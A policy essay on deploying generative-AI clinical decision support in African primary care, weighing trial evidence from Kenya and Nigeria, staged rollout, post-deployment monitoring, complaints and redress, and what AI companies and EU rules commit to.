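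A randomized trial later in 2025 followed patients much more closely. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 Penda patients and lost touch with only about 1 percent (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

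Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of other patients. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23 percent, but the data were consistent with anything from a 45 percent cut to an 8 percent increase. The adjustment is reasonable because some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. Still, this is weak evidence of a benefit because the AI group had the higher failure rate before adjustment.

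One of the researchers says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. At this trial's pace, recruiting them would take more than three years, and GPT-4o is already several generations old. Requiring clinics to wait for proof of better patient outcomes would therefore keep out almost every tool of this kind, including good ones. The tool also costs about 4 cents per patient, so even a small benefit could justify it.

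### A disappointing trial in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a similar idea at two clinics in Kano. Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after reading an AI model's advice. A doctor then examined and treated each patient, and later judged both plans without being told which was which. No patient received treatment based on the AI's advice.

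The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and said the AI helped them provide better care in 95 percent of visits. But the doctors saw no improvement in diagnosis. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell only from about 38 to 36 percent, while the number of tests the doctors thought useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

Academic doctors who read only the written notes for 59 selected patients clearly preferred the AI-assisted plans. Penda's evidence of better care also comes from doctors who read notes. AI Consult led clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the measured improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. However, the academics could have been right about some patients, since they had more training than the doctors on site and put more value on treating high blood pressure.

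The health workers also could not reliably tell good advice from bad. They followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. They reported an AI error in 0.5 percent of visits, so a deployer who relied on their reports would have thought the tool almost never made mistakes.

### What Penda had that ordinary clinics lack

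Penda had kept electronic records since 2017, and its managers could see the AI's responses, which numbered more than 8,000 a day. Before the study, Penda's quality team had audited an earlier version of the tool on 100 cases. Any employee could file a safety report, and reviewers checked what the AI had advised in each case.

One report concerned a baby who died after coming in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The AI had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts were not reliably visible in the first weeks. Penda's staff also watched clinicians at work and found that the software responded too slowly to be useful.

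At first, clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved almost as often as their colleagues, whose alerts Penda recorded but did not display. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent. Clinicians with the tool made 4 percent fewer treatment errors than their colleagues in the first month, a difference that could be chance, and 13 percent fewer afterwards. A clinic that bought the same software without this follow-up might get little benefit and never find out.

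The randomized trial added phone calls to every patient on days 3 and 14, and an independent board that could recommend stopping. Researchers, rather than the state, provided these safeguards. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit.

Patients' behaviour would have been a poor substitute for this monitoring. Korom and colleagues found that 8 percent of patients given inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12 percent of those given only appropriate ones. Patients may have been happier when they left with the medicine they wanted.

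Even Penda's monitoring could miss rare harm. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool among about 4,700 patients in the AI group. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with a rate of up to one in 1,560 patients, or about 250 cases a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. Agweyu and colleagues also warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation committed $50 million to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*). The commitment came months before the randomized trial's results and about a year after the United States closed its aid agency (Adegoke, 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). Cuts in aid make waiting more harmful to patients, but they also leave less money for monitoring.

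### The arguments for sequencing and for speed

The Brookings essay that warned of premature automation opens with a hospital in Gabon where nurses keep patient records by hand and sometimes misplace whole histories. Nobody there could do what Penda's managers did. The essay argues that Africa's greatest risk is adopting AI too early. It recommends that countries first set rules for data, build digital payment and identity systems, and then introduce AI through pilots at a pace their economies can absorb.

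The essay's main concern is economic. Nearly 12 million Africans enter the job market each year, but employers create only about 3 million formal jobs, so automating call centres and back offices could do a lot of damage. This risk to jobs isn't a reason to keep a diagnostic aid out of an understaffed clinic. The essay's argument for digital records applies better to health, because a clinic without them can neither run a tool like AI Consult nor check its results. But it gives no estimate of what patients would lose while a country built these foundations.

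The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* (2026) argues for adopting AI at scale. It says poorer countries have fewer old systems to replace, and points out that Germany and Japan caught up in the 19th century by adopting technologies others had invented. It advises governments against regulating technologies nobody has deployed yet, and against endless pilots.

The two sides partly agree. The institute also wants electricity, data systems and independent checks on AI in place, and warns that "premature scaling without learning can amplify harm". Brookings accepts that Africa should adopt AI, and disputes only how and when. Neither estimates how long a country should wait.

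Both organisations have funders with an interest in AI. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025), another essay Brookings published, discloses that Google is an unrestricted donor to Brookings. Google sells AI, so if anything the case for sequencing runs against Google's interest.

The institute's funding is more concerning. According to the New Statesman, the foundation of Oracle founder Larry Ellison has given or pledged the institute at least £257 million since 2021. Lighthouse Reports (2025) worked out the full extent of this funding from the institute's accounts and US non-profit records. Oracle sells cloud computing and databases, which governments would need more of if they followed the institute's advice. According to Agência Pública, the institute replies that Ellison is one of many major funders and that it ringfences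 donations. The institute's paper also warns governments against depending on a single supplier.

The Gates Foundation has funded both the testing and the adoption of AI. Besides the new clinic programme, it funded the randomized trial at Penda and helped fund the Nigerian one. It also granted the Tony Blair Institute $350,000 to strengthen Ethiopia's national AI institute (Gates Foundation, *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, 2025).

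### A worked comparison

An invented example shows when waiting would be worthwhile. Suppose a clinic tool leads to 800 more good outcomes than bad ones each month. In month 13, the developer updates the model, and the tool then leads to 500 more bad outcomes than good ones each month until somebody notices and restores the old version. The health ministry can deploy the tool now or spend a year building a system that would catch such a fault within two months.

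| Net better outcomes over 36 months | Bad update in month 13 | No bad update |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with detection that takes 2 months | +26,200 | +28,800 |
| Wait a year to build 2-month detection | +16,600 | +19,200 |
| Deploy now, with detection that takes 24 months | −2,400 | +28,800 |

The first total, for example, combines 12 good months (+9,600), two bad months (−1,000) and 22 more good months (+17,600). If good detection is already available, deploying now is best whether or not the bad update comes. Waiting makes sense only if detection would otherwise be slow, which means longer than about nine months when the wait is a year and the bad update is certain.

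The ministry doesn't know whether a bad update will come. If the probability of one is *p*, deploying with 24-month detection yields 28,800 − 31,200*p* on average, and waiting yields 19,200 − 2,600*p*. Waiting is better on average when *p* is above about 0.34.

The chance of a bad update can be higher than it seems because developers update models often. If a tool went through eight updates and each had a 5 percent chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad update would be about 34 percent.

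### What the sum leaves out

A ministry that looks only at a tool's net effect can miss the people it harms. A net gain of 800 could mean 800 people helped and nobody hurt, or 2,000 helped and 1,200 hurt. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* describes a randomized trial that gave Kenyan business owners an AI assistant. The assistant had no clear effect on average revenue and profit. But it made owners who had been doing badly do nearly 10 percent worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent. The two groups seem to have received similar advice but acted on different parts of it.

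Waiting also harms people, such as the patient whose heart defect a clinician misses during the year without the tool. Their losses are just as real, though they are harder to identify than people harmed by its errors.

The sum also counts a death and a week of unnecessary illness as one worse outcome each. If the bad update's harms were mostly irreversible, the ministry might count each one as two worse outcomes. Waiting would then be better if the chance of a bad update exceeded about one in four.

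Lost trust could make the damage last beyond the 36 months. Parents who learn that a tool gave bad advice for two years may refuse a better one. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that safety speeds adoption for this reason, and they credit M-Pesa's growth partly to its security and institutional backing. Their argument is plausible, though M-Pesa's safeguards came from conditions in a letter, years before Kenya had detailed payments regulations.

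M-Pesa's history also raises a problem with waiting, because governments often build oversight only after people have adopted a technology and started to complain about it. If the ministry waited a year but built nothing, it would do worse than by deploying at once. If detection took 24 months, the total would be −12,000 instead of −2,400 with a bad update in month 13, and 19,200 instead of 28,800 without one. Some faults, like the slow responses at Penda that earlier testing missed, are also hard to find without real use. So a decision to wait should come with a budget, a deadline and someone responsible for building the detection system.

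### Staged deployment

Between deploying everywhere and waiting, a ministry can release a tool in stages and expand it only as evidence accumulates. Penda shows how this could work:

1. **Run the tool silently.** In what Penda calls *shadow mode*, the AI reads real notes and records its advice, but clinicians don't see it. Reviewers can look for dangerous advice before it reaches a patient.
2. **Give it to some clinicians.** Choosing them at random creates a comparison group, so the ministry can tell whether a change in errors comes from the tool or from something else, such as a malaria season.
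3. **Expand, pause or withdraw it.** The ministry should decide beforehand what results would lead to each, because it will be harder to stop once officials have announced a success.
4. **Treat each major update as a new tool.** Some clinics keep the old version until others have tried the new one.

In the worked example, suppose the ministry gave the tool to a quarter of clinics during the year it spent building detection. That would add 2,400 better outcomes to the total for waiting, whether or not the bad update came in month 13. This staged rollout would be better than deploying everywhere with slow detection if the chance of a bad update exceeded about one in four.

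Releasing updates in stages could prevent more harm. If a tenth of clinics received the bad update first and the ministry caught the fault in two months, patients would lose 260 better outcomes instead of 2,600. But a fault that shows up only in rare injuries takes longer to detect when fewer patients are exposed. If detection took ten times as long, the loss would again be 2,600. Staging therefore works best when testers can find faults by checking the AI's answers, without waiting for enough patients to be harmed.

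A large rollout can also provide evidence that a single clinic chain can't. If the 1,000 clinics in the OpenAI and Gates Foundation programme joined in random order, researchers could compare the early ones with those still waiting. Reaching 139,000 patients would take only 139 from each clinic, although a trial that randomizes whole clinics would need more patients. The last clinics to join would lose some months of benefit, but they would have to wait anyway if the programme couldn't reach everyone at once.

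Staging is harder for a chatbot that anyone can download, because no ministry decides who gets it. The developer can still release it one language and one subject at a time. For instance, the chatbot could answer farming questions in Tigrinya straight away, but refer parents who ask about children's medicines to a clinic or poison centre until Tigrinya speakers have checked its answers. Where no clinic or poison centre is within reach, a refusal leaves the parent without advice, so the developer should check those answers first.

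## What meeting these duties involves

Having Tigrinya speakers check dosing answers before release would prevent some harm, but they will miss some faults, and the next update may add new ones. To catch those, the developer itself has to make up for the weak steps in the detection chain.

| Step it supports | Measure | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Before any harm | Test in local languages before launch | Repeat some of the published test questions |
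| Before any harm, and noticing | Pay local evaluators | Ask the evaluators whether their contract lets them publish |
| Noticing | Review samples of real conversations | Have an independent evaluator inside the company count how many the reviewers read, by language |
| Attributing and reporting | Take complaints by phone and WhatsApp | Send test complaints and time the replies |
| Combining and investigating | Share incident reports with local bodies | See whether the reports include faults that clinics found independently |
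| Acting | Name a contact with power to act | Call without warning and ask for a drill |
| Acting | Plan for rollback and withdrawal | Watch a rehearsal and time it |

### Testing with local clinicians

Test questions should come from local parents and nurses. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports an example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. In some African languages, people describe a woman's waters breaking with words that literally mean "thrown away water", so a model could miss an emergency. A developer that wrote its questions in English and translated them with software would probably never test that phrase.

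One standard for comparison is the testing OpenAI did before releasing ChatGPT for Clinicians to American clinicians, which covered 6,924 conversations. Physicians rated 99.6 percent of the responses, all but about 28, safe and accurate, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Clinicians and HealthBench Professional*. Checking a tenth as many conversations in Hausa would take one clinician about 58 hours, at five minutes each. The developer would have to repeat at least part of the test whenever it changed the model.

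The evaluators also need to know which drugs and tests local clinics have. OpenEvidence, a US company whose software answers clinicians' questions using medical research, has had 45 Rwandan doctors and nurses test its software and flag its shortcomings. One problem they are looking for is advice that relies on a drug or test approved in the United States that a local clinician can't get. Resolve to Save Lives' announcement, *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting*, does not state whether anyone pays the clinicians.

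Without pay, clinicians from understaffed clinics are unlikely to keep testing every update for years. But if the developer pays them, they have a reason to be lenient. The developer could instead fund a local university to employ them, under a contract that lets the university publish whatever they find.

The number of languages is a harder problem. At the meeting Digital Watch covered, the director of the Masakhane African Language Hub, which develops language technology, said that Africa has more than 2,000 languages and that the hub works on 50 of them. If reviewers were paid the same as Facebook's contractors, two for each of 2,000 languages would cost about $48 million a year. Finding and managing 4,000 people would probably be harder than paying them. A developer would have to start with the languages most of its users speak and restrict use of its AI on the riskiest subjects in the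 others.

### Reading real conversations

Tests include only the questions that somebody thought to ask. To find other faults, reviewers have to read what people actually type.

Suppose the dosing chatbot has a million conversations a month in one language, of which 10,000 are about children's doses, and each of those has a 1-in-1,000 chance of containing a wrong dose. Reviewers would need a random sample of about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong dose, and reading the sample would take 25,000 hours at five minutes per conversation. If software first picked out the conversations about children's doses, they would need to read only about 3,000, which would take 250 hours. But the software would have to recognise those conversations in that language, and it might well miss the same unusual wordings that the chatbot misinterprets.

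This monitoring reduces users' privacy. People ask chatbots about HIV, abortion and violent husbands. If a language has few speakers, the reviewer may come from the same district as the user and recognise her from her village and her illness, even after software has removed her name. The police may also demand stored conversations. In a country where abortion is a crime, records a developer kept to catch wrong doses could become evidence against the women who asked for help.

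A developer can reduce these risks by showing reviewers only the relevant question and answer, choosing reviewers from another region, and deleting conversations after, say, 90 days. Some of these precautions make failures harder to detect. If a nurse began to suspect the chatbot four months after an overdose, the conversation would be gone unless the mother still had it on her phone. Software can also group similar conversations and show staff only a summary of each large group. This protects individuals, but a fault in a language with few speakers may never produce a group large enough to be summarized.

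Asking users for permission helps only if they can refuse. In the Worldcoin case, a Kenyan judge held that consent obtained by offering cryptocurrency was not freely given. A parent with no other source of medical advice might feel similar pressure, so the chatbot should also answer people who decline. People who agree may ask different questions from those who decline, and reviewers can fill some of that gap by sending the chatbot invented questions, which don't expose anyone's private information.

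### Complaints, and someone who can act on them

A mother who complains through WhatsApp can forward the chatbot's answer, so the investigator doesn't have to rely on her memory of it. If she can't write, she can leave a voice message. People without smartphones need a free phone line, which takes more staff. People won't report errors they don't notice, so complaints can't replace the review of conversations.

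The people who answer also need to be able to offer redress. If a wrong dose put a child in hospital, the family needs help with the bill. A developer could set aside money for treatment and pay small claims without requiring a lawsuit, once it had confirmed that the chatbot gave the wrong answer. It would sometimes pay for an illness the chatbot didn't cause, but investigating the cause could easily cost more than paying a $50 claim.

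Facebook's staff heard several warnings about Myanmar and passed some to colleagues, with little result. A named contact therefore needs the authority to immediately stop the AI from responding on one subject in one language, and can justify the decision afterwards. The block could expire after 72 hours unless a specialist confirmed the fault, which would limit the damage from mistaken complaints. Companies may resist basing the contact in the country because local operations can make them easier to sue there, as Meta's case in Kenya suggests.

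The developer should also tell local bodies what it has found. Existing reporting laws are a poor model. Gomez and colleagues (2026) compared California's rules with the EU's and found no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, and no duty to report near misses. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps in other jurisdictions. A developer could voluntarily go further by sending the health ministry, the poison centre and a university a monthly list of confirmed wrong doses, including those that nobody followed. The list is less likely to go unread if several bodies receive it, but perhaps none of them can order a correction.

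Restoring an earlier version of the model can stop an error quickly, but it also brings back any faults the update had fixed. It doesn't help a mother who already has the wrong instructions on her phone. If the developer has kept the conversations, it can find the accounts that received the wrong answer and send them a correction, as hospitals trace patients who have a faulty hip implant.

A plan for withdrawing the tool has to cover the clinics that use it. After two years, some may have stopped buying printed guidelines or training staff to work without AI. The clinics need notice and a substitute, whether the developer withdraws the tool because it is dangerous or because a grant has run out.

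### Three ways a model reaches its users

How many of these measures a developer can carry out depends on how it releases the model.

| Route | What the developer can see | How it can correct a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Its own app | Conversations, within the limits of its privacy rules | Change the model or the app for everyone |
| Another company's product | Often the requests, but seldom who sent them or what happened next | Change the model, or press the other company to change its product |
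| Open weights, which anyone can download | Nothing, unless users choose to report | Publish a new version, which users may not install |

A developer can take all seven measures for its own app, and often nobody else can. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its paid plans. An offer like this can bring in millions of users with no clinic, charity or ministry to review their conversations or take their complaints. Before such an offer begins, the developer could hire reviewers and complaints staff who speak the country's languages.

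When a developer's model reaches users through another company's product, the two companies divide the work. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenEvidence announced that they would extend OpenEvidence's service to doctors in about 100 countries, including free access in Uganda, Sudan and Haiti. Anthropic supplies the underlying technology and OpenEvidence adapts it to each region, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Is Taking Medical AI Global With a New Partnership* (2026). OpenEvidence deals with clinicians, so it is better placed to take complaints and check whether the advice fits the supplies available locally. Anthropic may have to correct the model, and could check whether the same fault affects its other customers. Their contract could specify which company responds when a nurse in Haiti reports a problem, and how soon OpenEvidence must tell Anthropic about a dangerous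 error.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly can neither monitor its use nor recall it. Google's MedGemma 1.5 4B, for example, interprets medical images and extracts data from laboratory reports, and is free for research and commercial use, according to CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*. The developer of such a model can still publish its test results by language, run a mailing list for safety warnings and correct the version on its website.

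Open weights also make failures easier to detect in two ways. Local researchers can test the model without asking for permission, whereas Amnesty could not get access to the Indian welfare software it wanted to audit. And a clinic that runs the model on its own computer can review patients' conversations without sending them to a foreign company. Many small clinics can't organise that review alone, so whoever installs the model would have to organise it.

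### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

In May 2026, Anthropic and the Gates Foundation committed $200 million over four years to health, education and economic mobility. Low- and middle-income countries will receive the largest part, for health. OpenAI's programme with the same foundation, Horizon 1000, will expand from Rwanda to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, according to HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026). The companies' own announcements contain these commitments:

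| | Anthropic and the Gates Foundation | OpenAI and the Gates Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Size | $200 million over four years | $50 million, to reach 1,000 clinics by 2028 |
| Evaluation | Public benchmarks and evaluation frameworks for health, education and farming | Measuring success by "what meaningfully improves care", with no method given |
| Monitoring after launch | None stated | None stated |
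| Complaints and redress | None stated | None stated |
| Incident reports and withdrawal | None stated | None stated |
| Openness | Publishing its "thinking and decision-making" | "Learning openly along the way" |

The agreements behind these announcements may contain more about monitoring. OpenAI also knows what good monitoring looks like, because it took part in the first study at Penda Health, where staff reviewed safety reports and fixed problems with how the tool worked. But a Rwandan patient can't tell from the announcement whether the 1,000 clinics will have similar monitoring.

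Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic's planned benchmarks are meant to let researchers and governments see how AI systems perform on health tasks, and that the partnership will fund open datasets for African languages. A ministry could use these benchmarks to compare models before buying one, but not to find out what a particular clinic's chatbot has told patients.

The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* describes the partnership as four times the size of OpenAI's. The difference per year is smaller, because Anthropic's commitment covers four years and OpenAI's covers three at most. Both totals include technical support and the companies' own technology as well as money. Still, local monitoring would take only a small share. One percent of the $200 million, spread over four years, would be $500,000 a year, enough for about 40 reviewers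 at the pay of Facebook's contractors.

Companies' other commitments mostly concern data and testing. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, major AI companies agreed to share usage data and develop tests of performance in many languages, according to Digital Watch. In September, the Gates Foundation brought together Anthropic, Google, the OpenAI Foundation and dozens of others to improve AI in underrepresented languages (ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026)). Better language data could prevent some mistranslations, and usage data could show where many people ask about medicines, but neither gives harmed users anywhere to complain.

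This pattern may exist partly because a company can use a dataset or a benchmark to improve its product in every market, while a complaints line in Hausa mainly produces costs and bad news. Amir Banifatemi, the chief responsible AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, told the New Delhi meeting that "there is no penalty of not being safe". That overstates the case, since Meta has paid billions in the United States, but it is nearly true in most of the countries these programmes serve.

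The Gates Foundation has unusual influence because it funds both companies' programmes. It has committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). The foundation could require the same monitoring and complaints system in both, as well as the independent evaluation that Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to demand.

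### Could evaluators inside the companies help?

Outsiders can test a complaints line, but they would need to see private data to check whether a company really reviews its Hausa conversations. Evaluators who work inside the company could check this.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to admit independent evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists a September 2026 agreement with the consultancy Accenture, under which the two companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of employees. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with an agreed scope.

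It is unclear whether any of these evaluators looks at how AI is used in countries where institutions for detecting its failures are weak. METR is best known for testing what models can do without human help, and Anthropic describes the Accenture work only as "independent evaluation of frontier AI". State bodies are unlikely to do this work instead, because, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, the mandates of the AI safety institutes don't include monitoring systems already in use.

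The companies could add this to the evaluators' work at little cost. An evaluator could publish how many conversations reviewers read in each language, how many serious errors they found and how long each correction took, without revealing any conversation. About 1 percent of the money in the Accenture agreement would pay for two reviewers in each of 100 languages for all five years.

### Do EU rules protect users elsewhere?

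If companies won't act voluntarily, a law in a large market might make them. EU data-protection law changed company practice in many countries, because companies that had rebuilt their systems for storing and processing personal data had little reason to maintain weaker ones elsewhere. Supporters of the EU's AI Act hope to repeat this "Brussels effect" (Crum, 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism*).

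Schwab and colleagues summarise the two opposing views described earlier, which come from Iradukunda (2025) and Christoph (2026). Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice will reach users everywhere, because making a different model for each market would be expensive.

Christoph argues that a company can cheaply reserve its full documentation for European customers, because it has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part. But Christoph makes an exception for the most capable models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself. So the two disagree less about those models than it first seems.

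The answer probably differs from one measure to another. The law firm BCLP lists four examples of measures in the code:

- **Filtering the training data** changes the model for everyone who uses it.
- **Changing the model's behaviour** can also protect users everywhere, but a refusal trained mainly in English may fail in Hausa.
- **Releasing the model in stages** is easy to do differently in each country.
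- **Giving safety tools to deployers** is easy to limit to European customers.

Even the measures that carry over to other countries have a narrow purpose. The code's safety chapter deals with systemic risks, so a company could comply fully without ever testing whether its model gives correct children's medicine doses in Tigrinya.

Kenya's health ministry would benefit most from the documents, which are the easiest part to withhold. Christoph's essay *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026) describes how a company's compliance team can prepare a package for Europe alone or one that regulators elsewhere can also interpret. Companies that sign the code must already give the EU's AI Office a safety report before putting a model on the market. Removing the trade secrets and sending the ministry a copy would cost very little, though the report may contain nothing about Kenyan languages.

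Clinics that run small models offline may get even less. The code's transparency rules exempt open-source models unless they pose a systemic risk, according to the think tank interface. The developer of an exempt model may have no European documents to share.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about a model, access it or order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A European recall wouldn't require the developer to withdraw the model in Kenya, and DePuy kept selling its faulty hip implant in other countries for eight months after withdrawing it in Australia. But the recall would give Kenyan officials a specific reason to ask the developer why the model was still available there.
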